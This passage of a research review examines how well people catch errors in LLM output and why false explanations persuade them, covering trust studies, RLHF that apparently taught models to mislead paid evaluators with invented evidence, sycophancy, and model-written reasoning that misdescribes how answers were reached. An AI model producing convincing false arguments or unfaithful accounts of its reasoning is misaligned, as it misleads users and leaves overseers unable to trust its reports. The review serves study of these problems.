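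The trial measured harm to physicians' decisions, so we can't work out from it how often they spotted errors. Physicians who spotted an error would have avoided harm, but so would those who never read the recommendation. The comparison group received good AI advice, so the physicians given flawed advice may have scored lower partly because they lacked that help. A third group with no AI advice would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled.

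An earlier experiment did include a baseline without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

The clearest evidence on the effect of experience comes from radiology. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

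| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestion was only a category, without an LLM's fluent prose to support it. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the answer right, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI outputs more often.

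In *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot advice about medical symptoms, laypeople generally recognised accurate advice and often identified inaccurate advice as incorrect. The accuracy of the advice affected their trust more than anything else the researchers tested. Participants who considered their own health literacy low trusted the chatbot slightly more.

The physicians in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also gave worse ratings to misleading LLM answers about rare blood diseases, but after reading one, they often kept their original diagnosis or moved to a worse one. Keeping a diagnosis is weak evidence that the answer misled them, since a physician who recognized the answer as misleading would have done the same. The physicians who moved to a worse diagnosis are more worrying, because they may have followed advice they did not rate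 highly.

None of these experiments varied reading time alone. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and named slightly fewer errors. But their plans also matched their preferences more closely, which could have made them less critical. Extra time helps only readers who suspect that something needs checking. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes for each case, and the flawed advice still hurt their performance.

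### How users say they find errors

Survey results are more reassuring. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 68% of users said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Of those who had, most recognised them by poor content quality, and 5% relied on intuition or common sense. Of all users, 38% said they always verified LLM output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did.

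Some participants claimed to verify everything but also admitted accepting LLM summaries uncritically. One user checked answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me". Someone who follows this rule will catch clumsy errors but won't check a convincing hallucination.

Students describe similar habits. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of 96 useful comments, 46% described some form of verification. The others described judging the answer directly, most often because it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Students were also suspicious of answers that were too general, too long or off topic, and of answers without sources.

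About 70% of the comments on verification mentioned an independent check, such as looking in a textbook or running the code. The other 30% involved going back to the same model. Some students asked the question again to see whether the answer changed, while others asked the model for its sources or how confident it was. Asking again can reveal a guess, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Asking for sources is risky too. When the students described the hallucinations they had met, nearly a quarter of their comments on specific problems were about incorrect or non-existent sources.

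None of these surveys can show how many hallucinations people miss. The number that a person reports depends on three unknown quantities:

reported = (hallucinations met × hit rate) + false alarms

Someone who reports four hallucinations in a month, all of them real, may have encountered five and caught 80% of them, or encountered 40 and caught 10%. Both would feel the same to that person. Someone who reports none may have encountered none or missed every one. Somebody has to know which texts were wrong to tell these cases apart.

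Better questionnaires don't solve this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents ten questions about how reliable an LLM's output seems. The researchers tested the scale with 193 people, who gave consistent answers and rated the LLMs lower for verifiable sources than for factual accuracy. But the researchers did not check whether any of the output was true. They say the scale measures perceived reliability and that nobody has yet compared it with an objective measure.

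People can also overstate how carefully they check AI output. In the experiment on everyday plans, 143 of the 180 participants (79%) said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI in daily life. Together, the participants named only about a third of the planted errors, though they may be more careful when spending their own money.

### What carries over to explanations of behaviour

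The main experiments differ in what they measured as well as in their results:

| Study | People and material | Items with errors | Result for errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 27 people, descriptions of pictures | 60 of 120 | About 88% caught | About 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 180 people, everyday plans | 2 of 3 | 30% and 38% named | About 1% |
| Nahar and colleagues | 560 people, answers to general questions | 6 of 9 | Rated 3.7 (minor) and 3.0 (major) out of 5 without search results | Not applicable |
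| Trial with AI-trained physicians | 44 physicians, written cases | 3 of 6, for half of the physicians | First diagnosis right in 76%, against 91% with sound advice | Not applicable |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammograms | 12 of 50 | 20% to 46% classified correctly | Not applicable |

Errors were common in all of this material, and false alarms matter more when errors are rare. If only 5 of 100 explanations contained a hallucination, a reader who performed as well as the people in the picture experiment would flag four or five of those, along with 19 of the 95 sound ones. About four in five of the flags would be wrong, and a reader who kept finding nothing wrong might stop checking. A reader who performed like those in the experiment on plans would flag about three explanations, two of them correctly, and miss the other three hallucinations.

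The results of the picture experiment apply best to false facts about an agent's surroundings. If an explanation says that the engineer has already explored room (3, 0), a reader with the map can check whether that is true. People would probably catch most such errors if asked to check each statement, but they would catch fewer if they were reading the explanation for help, as the participants did with their plans. When the reader has to open and search a long log for the evidence, a closer comparison is the factual errors in the pilot study, which only one person in 21 found.

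False motives are harder to check because readers can't look them up. Search results helped Nahar and colleagues' participants because the answers to general questions are on the web, but no web page explains why this engineer moved east. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If that also applies to motives, readers will be most trusting of claims about motive, which they are least able to check. They are also likely to miss misleading omissions. *For the record* suggests that omissions in clinical notes may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to realise that something is missing.

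The benefit of expertise may not carry over to agents either. An experienced radiologist can examine the mammogram and reach their own conclusion. The equivalent for an agent would be knowing its policy, which is different from knowing its task. An experienced rescue worker would expect an engineer to clear rubble as soon as it found any, and so might find the false motive more believable than a novice would.

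Asking the LLM again, as some of the students do, would probably not have corrected the mistake about the engineer, because GPT-4 never identified the Search strategy when it wasn't given the rules that imitate the policy.

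## Why do false explanations convince people?

Many people accept explanations they cannot check. Experiments with LLM-written text show that people trust an answer more when it comes with an explanation, and when that explanation is long or sounds confident. Psychologists have suggested other causes, such as a habit of believing what we are told, but much of that work predates LLMs. Training may add to the problem, because developers reward LLMs for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

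The experiments mostly used factual questions, so applying their results to an agent's motives takes some inference.

### An explanation makes an answer look right

The best evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). They preregistered their main experiment, fixing its design and analysis before collecting data. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight difficult questions each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Every question had two possible answers and came with a response from "Theta", an invented AI system. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know that. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers prepared the responses with ChatGPT and the AI search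 engine Perplexity.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no sources, its explanations raised participants' agreement with its answers by 11 percentage points if the answer was right and by about 5 if it was wrong. The paper reports no significant difference between these increases. The explanations seem mainly to have made participants more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right, which signal detection theory calls a shift in bias.

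The 5-point rise is small and imprecise. Each figure in the table is based on 308 answers, and a rough calculation that treats them as independent gives a 95% interval from −2 to 11 points. The result is clearer when responses with and without sources are combined: agreement with wrong answers rises from 73% without explanations to 80% with them, with an interval from 2 to 11 points. So explanations probably did mislead some people, but people agreed with wrong answers most of the time even without explanations.

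Participants' opinions of the responses changed far more than their answers did. They rated, from 1 to 7, how well Theta had justified its answer. When a response included no sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.5 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones, so participants found wrong answers as well justified as right ones. When Theta was wrong, an explanation also raised participants' confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%.

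Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 in responses without an explanation. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links from an LLM, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who click on links may be more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain all of that difference.

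People were also more sceptical when an explanation visibly contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the figures as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is only about half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

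An early study had already found a larger effect. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, with 16 people for each kind of help. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool fact-checkers. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was right about 78% of them. These are the shares of claims that participants judged correctly with three of the kinds of help:

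| Help | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than chance. But each explanation included ChatGPT's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether the verdict or the reasons misled them.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much an explanation adds to the effect of an AI's wrong verdict. They had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", and others saw a verdict with an explanation by GPT-3. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised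 it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases the verdict had the larger effect, and the explanation increased that effect by a little over two fifths.

The researchers had GPT-3 argue for the wrong verdict and then selected its better attempts, so these explanations were not spontaneous hallucinations. The results show what a well-made false explanation can do, but not how much harm an average one does.

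Readers did pay some attention to what the explanations said. Belief in false headlines rose 0.35 points less when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), also reports that people found illogical explanations less credible. A false explanation of an agent's motive is usually logical, because the motive would account for the agent's move if it were real.

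People found weak explanations convincing before LLMs existed. Kim and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people found explanations compelling even when they had little content, or content that experts considered irrelevant.

### Length and a confident tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the style of an explanation affects how much people believe it. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that an LLM's answers were correct. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o wrote the responses in three tones, opening with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each tone came with a long explanation, a short one, or none.

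Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no true difference as if there was one.

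An earlier experiment in the same paper used the explanations the LLMs wrote by default. Participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers could not get much of it from the text.

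Tone strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be right. They gave the highest probabilities to answers that began "I am sure" and the lowest to those that began "I am not sure". Relying on tone is reasonable with a human expert, who usually hesitates because of real doubt, but here the researchers had told the LLM which tone to use, whether or not its answer was right. The unsure explanations often included reasons for doubt too, so part of the effect may come from their content.

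Most participants had little information other than the LLM's explanation. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions.

More text can also make people surer without changing their minds. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with the help of ChatGPT. They then had them try again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or for a step-by-step explanation. Participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

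The effect of fluency is harder to isolate. Kim and colleagues suggest that users without the time or knowledge to judge an explanation rely on how smoothly it reads. That seems likely, but neither they nor Steyvers and colleagues tested it directly by comparing a smooth and a clumsy version of the same false explanation.

### Believing by default

In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept a statement as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a separate effort. A tired or distracted reader may never make that effort. Timothy Levine, who studies deception, similarly argues that people in conversation assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. He argues that this usually serves them well because most of what people tell each other is true.

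Both ideas grew out of research on human statements and liars, but some results with LLM text fit them. Participants in Si and colleagues' study spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, as if nothing had alerted them. In Kim and colleagues' study, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself. Those contradictions may have been the kind of trigger that Levine has in mind. The brain recordings from the picture experiment also fit both ideas, because they suggested that missed errors set off no checking.

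Other causes could produce the same results. A reader who has doubts but can't resolve them would also spend no longer on a wrong explanation than on a correct one. And a default of believing can't fully explain why people accept errors, because they do so even when their task is to look for them. Si and colleagues' participants accepted errors even though they had been asked to decide whether each claim was true.

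### Feeling that one understands

People often overrate their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices and then explain, step by step, how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

An explanation of an agent's behaviour could produce a similar illusion of understanding. Someone who reads that the engineer is going to clear some rubble may feel that they understand the engineer, and have no reason to ask more until it walks past the rubble. This fits the result of Kim and colleagues' experiment, where explanations made people less interested in asking follow-up questions whether they supported a right answer or a wrong one. In the 2025 search-and-rescue study, people's preferences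 also did not reliably indicate which explanations helped them predict behaviour.

Danry and colleagues offer the only evidence here that relates how much people think they know to their belief in false explanations. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points, p = 0.02). The researchers found no such relation when participants saw only a wrong verdict. They suggest overconfidence as one possible reason.

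The evidence is weak because the researchers didn't test what participants knew. Participants rated their own knowledge after judging the headline, so some may have called themselves knowledgeable because they had just formed an opinion. This was also one of many such tests. Neither trust in AI nor scores on a test of reflective thinking changed how much the explanations added to the persuasiveness of a wrong verdict.

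### Errors that people expect

The search-and-rescue studies suggested that errors are harder to catch when they match what the reader expects, since GPT-4 and the participants both seemed to default to Rescue. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest this, although their study wasn't designed to test it. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to be the popular ones. When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them.

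LLMs may be especially likely to make errors that people find believable. In Si and colleagues' study, participants working without help correctly judged 61% of the claims ChatGPT got right, but only 49% of the claims it got wrong. Because human reviewers tend to be wrong about the same things as the LLM, they catch fewer of its errors than their average accuracy would suggest.

False explanations can also move people away from what they believed. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed participants' ratings of headlines more than honest explanations did. Part of this difference may come from the limits of the rating scale. A person who already rates a false headline at 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 can lower that rating by only half a point when an honest AI confirms that the headline is false, but can raise it by up to 3.5 points when a deceptive AI claims that it is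 true.

### When checking does not pay

People may accept a doubtful explanation because checking it would take too much effort. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, apply a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics. They propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task, either by doing it alone or by verifying the AI's prediction, against what they would gain. The framework predicts that an explanation will reduce overreliance if it makes engaging worthwhile, but not if it makes engaging no easier.

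The comparison is simple to write down. Let *p* be the probability that an explanation is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would expose the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *C* the cost of the check. Ignoring false alarms, checking pays when

p × d × L > C

Si and colleagues' participants needed about 2.5 minutes for a claim when they read Wikipedia passages and 1 minute when they read ChatGPT's explanation, so suppose that a check costs 1.5 minutes. The other numbers are invented. An agent's explanations are wrong 5% of the time, a check exposes half of the errors, and a missed error takes 30 minutes to put right. The expected saving from a check is

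0.05 × 0.5 × 30 = 0.75 minutes

which is half of what the check costs. A user who wants to save time should not check. After 100 explanations they will hold about five false beliefs about the agent, and they will still have come out ahead. The check starts to pay when a missed error costs more than an hour.

This assumes that the user knows how often the explanations are wrong. If a confident tone leads them to believe that the rate is 1% when it is really 5%, they will think a check is worthwhile only if an error would waste at least five hours. Readers can rarely look up an agent's motives, so *d* may be close to zero for false motives, and then even a very serious error does not justify the time spent checking.

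Checking can also replace one kind of mistake with another. In Si and colleagues' study, people who read passages did 19 points better than those who read explanations when ChatGPT was wrong, but 8 points worse when it was right. With those figures, the passages lead to more correct judgements only if ChatGPT is wrong more than about 30% of the time:

19p > 8(1 − p), so p > 8/27 ≈ 30%

Because ChatGPT was wrong about only 22% of the claims, people who read the passages ended up about as accurate overall as people who read its explanations (73%, compared with 74%), though they spent two and a half times as long. The 30% is approximate because it comes from only 16 people for each kind of help. It also counts every mistake equally, although a single wrong belief about an agent with access to a bank account could matter more than many small ones.

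It is less clear how far people actually make this comparison. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never opened a source, and those who did spent about twice as long on the question. This fits the framework, especially since everyone received $3.75 regardless of how many answers they got right. But participants may not have thought of checking. Paying them more for correct answers would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

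### Training on human approval

The causes so far concern readers. Training may affect how convincing an LLM's errors are in the first place. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

1. People judge a sample of the LLM's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements.
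3. They adjust the LLM so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model.

The truth affects this process only through the people's judgements. If they approve of a certain kind of error, the reward model learns to score it highly and the LLM learns to produce it, even if nobody intends this.

A little algebra shows when it is likely to happen. Suppose an LLM's answers are correct with probability *q*, and that raters approve of a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

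approval = q × a + (1 − q) × f

Training can raise raters' approval of an LLM's answers by making more of them correct or by making the wrong ones more convincing. For example, if half of the answers are correct, and raters approve of 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, total approval is 55%. If the LLM learns to argue better for its wrong answers, so that raters approve of 65% of them, total approval rises to 67.5% without any more correct answers. To get the same gain through accuracy alone, the LLM would have to be right about 92% of the time. On a hard task, learning to argue better may be much easier than becoming that accurate.

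The change also weakens the incentive to be right. Correcting a wrong answer originally raised its chance of approval by 30 points, but now raises it by only 5.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgements of arguments about such stories. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators usually relied on a few simple tests.

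The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes and access to the story, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct judgements. RLHF raised their approval of the models' outputs but barely changed how often the outputs were correct:

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
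|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used all three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become lazier.

The story model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterward, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up. Incorrect programs also became harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote for them. These comparisons come close to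 testing whether polish makes false explanations more convincing, although RLHF changed many features of the text at once.

Later work has cast serious doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task did not receive the story as input, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model being trained received only a short opening portion of each story. GPT-4o classified that portion as lacking the information needed to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could learn little except how to persuade.

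Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three settings, the stories with the general reward model. This time they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%.

They attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but one of their tests doesn't fit that claim. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. It had fallen when they reran the original set-up, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have made some difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, but they found that the original code had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

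Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters often can't check a long source. Chandna and colleagues point out that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentioned this. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and write that this has happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' feedback. But they object to the claim that Wen and colleagues showed how large the effect is under ordinary conditions.

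Part of the original finding still holds despite that objection. The human evaluators did have the stories, and they still approved of many more wrong answers after RLHF. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to write false arguments that fool people who are paid to be right and have the evidence in front of them, though not that models usually learn this.

The flawed set-up may be a fair model of how people rate explanations of an agent's motives. A rater who reads that the engineer moved east to clear rubble has no access to the engineer's policy, much as the reward model had no access to the story, so the rater can judge only whether the motive sounds sensible. Better training data would help with facts about the map, which raters can check, but would do little for claims about motives unless raters also saw how the agent behaved later. This is an inference from how the training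 works, since nobody in this dispute tested explanations of agents.

Training may also strengthen an LLM's tendency to tell people what they expect to hear. Uncritical agreement with the user is usually called *sycophancy*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences skews the reward, which in turn changes the LLM's behaviour. If raters prefer explanations that match their assumptions about an agent, the same process could train an LLM to repeat those assumptions.

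### Which causes have the best evidence?

The best-supported reason is that simply having an explanation makes a wrong answer more believable. Kim and colleagues and Danry and colleagues both randomised whether people saw an LLM-written explanation, and found that those who saw one believed wrong answers more. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the explanation had only a modest effect on people's final answers, and most of the influence came from seeing the LLM's answer itself.

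A confident tone and greater length are the next reasons false explanations convince people. Steyvers and colleagues varied both directly and found, with three LLMs, that they raised people's confidence in the answers. However, someone can feel more confident without acting differently.

Agreement with prior expectations probably ranks third. Kim and colleagues found a large difference, but it is a by-product of how they chose their questions. The effort of checking comes next. It explains why so few people opened the sources, but the LLM experiments did not test whether changing the effort or the stakes would change how people behave.

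It is reasonable to believe that RLHF, which trains models on human approval, can make their errors more convincing. The reasoning is sound, but the best-known experiment is in dispute, and there is no good estimate of the size of this effect in current models.

In this setting, the evidence is weakest that people believe what they read by default and that they overrate their own understanding. Both tendencies have a basis in psychology, but the evidence from LLM text is indirect, and other causes would explain it equally well. A simple experiment could test the second tendency. People would read a false explanation of an agent, rate how well they understand the agent, predict its next few moves, and then rate their understanding again.

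## Can people learn why a model acted by reading its own account?

People can learn only part of why a model acted by reading its own account. Careful readers can catch errors inside the text, such as a wrong sum. But an account can be coherent and correct in every line and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer, and readers can't detect this from the text alone. When researchers asked people to pick out the steps that had influenced a model's reasoning, the participants did barely better than chance. Some researchers argue that the text is still useful evidence, especially when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing anything down.

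### A correct explanation of the wrong method

For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked inside the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel. One roughly estimated the total, and the other worked out the exact last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught at school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

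Carrying the 1 does give 95, so the arithmetic in that explanation is correct. The only false part is the claim that Claude used this method, which a reader can't check without seeing inside the model.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do addition without such a guide. If so, nothing in its training required its explanation to match the method it uses.

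Claude gave that explanation after it had answered. Reasoning text can influence the answer because it comes first, but it may still be misleading. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what the researchers saw inside it. When it needed the cosine of a large number, its steps sometimes included a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of. When the researchers gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted number.

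Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the model may have done a calculation even if the method found no trace of one. Anthropic also says that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours. The technical paper behind these examples, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), studied only this one model. The examples show that such false accounts occur, but not how often.

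### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning text the model used. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the texts while solving 15 school maths problems. The problems were easy for both the models and the participants, so difficult maths can't explain the results.

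The researchers measured influence by deleting sentences:

1. They split each text into sentences, which they called steps, and chose one as the target.
2. They deleted one earlier step and left the rest of the text alone.
3. They had the model write the target step again from the shortened text.
4. They had another LLM rate the similarity of the old and new versions out of 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted step had influenced the target, and 8 or more meant that it had not. They ignored ratings in between.

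In symbols, step *s_c* influences a later step *s_t* if

M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c)

where *q* is the maths problem, *M* gives the model's next sentence, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The models always chose the most likely next word, so chance could not change the sentence. The researchers never deleted the step just before the target, because the model would simply have written that step again.

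They then gave 50 questions to 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each question showed a reasoning text up to the target step, with four of the earlier steps marked. Participants had to pick the one marked step that had influenced the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would have begun without that step. The highest scorers earned a bonus.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A background in science or technology made no significant difference, and neither did experience with AI or familiarity with reasoning texts. People spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, but spending longer didn't help.

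Pooling their answers helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer. These majority answers were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its results section, but only 40% corresponds to a whole number of questions (10 of 25). Majority answers unrelated to the truth would still be right on 10 or more questions about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that groups do better than chance.

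Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. With 80 participants, the standard error of the Qwen score is about 0.8 points, so bad luck in guessing probably doesn't explain it. People seem to have been drawn to particular wrong steps. But only about half of the 50 questions used Qwen's texts, and another set of questions might have given a different score.

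### Why "Okay, let's see" was the right answer

One of the questions shows what the test involved. Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that a pair costs $5 + $3 = $8 and that eight pairs cost $64, which is correct. Its next sentence, the target, was "Wait, is that right?" Without the influential step, it would have started a sentence about the total cost instead. Participants had these four options:

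| Option | Step in the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see." |
| B | A restatement of the normal price and the discount |
| C | A remark that every other glass is therefore cheaper |
| D | The calculation that 60% of $5 is $3 |

The correct answer is A, because the model no longer stopped to check when the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see". Most people who agreed on an answer chose D, which is sensible, since someone who asks "is that right?" usually doubts a calculation. Nothing in the maths explains why the opening matters. Perhaps a casual opening makes a casual "Wait" more likely later, but a reader could only guess at that.

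Option D was wrong because the sentence after it repeats that every second glass costs $3, so the model could still find the price there when D was missing. This kind of repetition is a weakness in the test, and it also occurs in a question about sheep in three cities. Most people chose the step stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the model repeated that fact just before the target.

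The test therefore counts a step as uninfluential if the text repeats its content elsewhere, even if the model needs that content. Participants had clear instructions to think about deleting a step, but many may have looked for the information the model relied on. That information usually matters more to someone who wants to understand the answer.

The test also concerns the model's next sentence, not its final answer. A model that skips "Wait, is that right?" may still answer $64. Levy and colleagues hold that people must recognise these influences to understand how the model uses its text. That seems too strict, because a reader can follow why a pair of glasses costs $8 without knowing how "Okay, let's see" affects what the model writes next.

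The result matters more to someone trying to predict a model's behaviour. Suppose a stray phrase earlier in an agent's reasoning text causes it to double-check before deleting a file. A user who thinks it checked because the file was important will expect it to check before deleting the next important file, but it may not.

### Finding a mistake is easier

People do much better when the error is in the text itself. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats, with errors planted in some of the solutions. With ordinary step-by-step text, participants found the step with the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported errors in only 7.7% of the error-free solutions.

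The solutions averaged about four steps, and the researchers asked people to look for errors, which were wrong calculations or false premises. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the two percentages together are based on at most 50 judgements. They still show how well people can do when the text is short and they can check the mistake.

The same study asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 for step-by-step text, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When asked which step introduced an important supporting fact, they agreed barely more than chance (0.07). This disagreement shows that the text did not make either step obvious, but it doesn't measure how many people were wrong, because Lim and colleagues did not test which steps had actually influenced GPT-5.

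A more organised layout didn't solve the problem. In the most popular format, GPT-5 wrote a plan before carrying it out. Participants found only 57.1% of the errors in that format and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the sound solutions. They also agreed slightly less about which step was most important than they did with ordinary step-by-step text.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers can also test a reasoning text without readers. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check the reasoning text for any mention of that influence.

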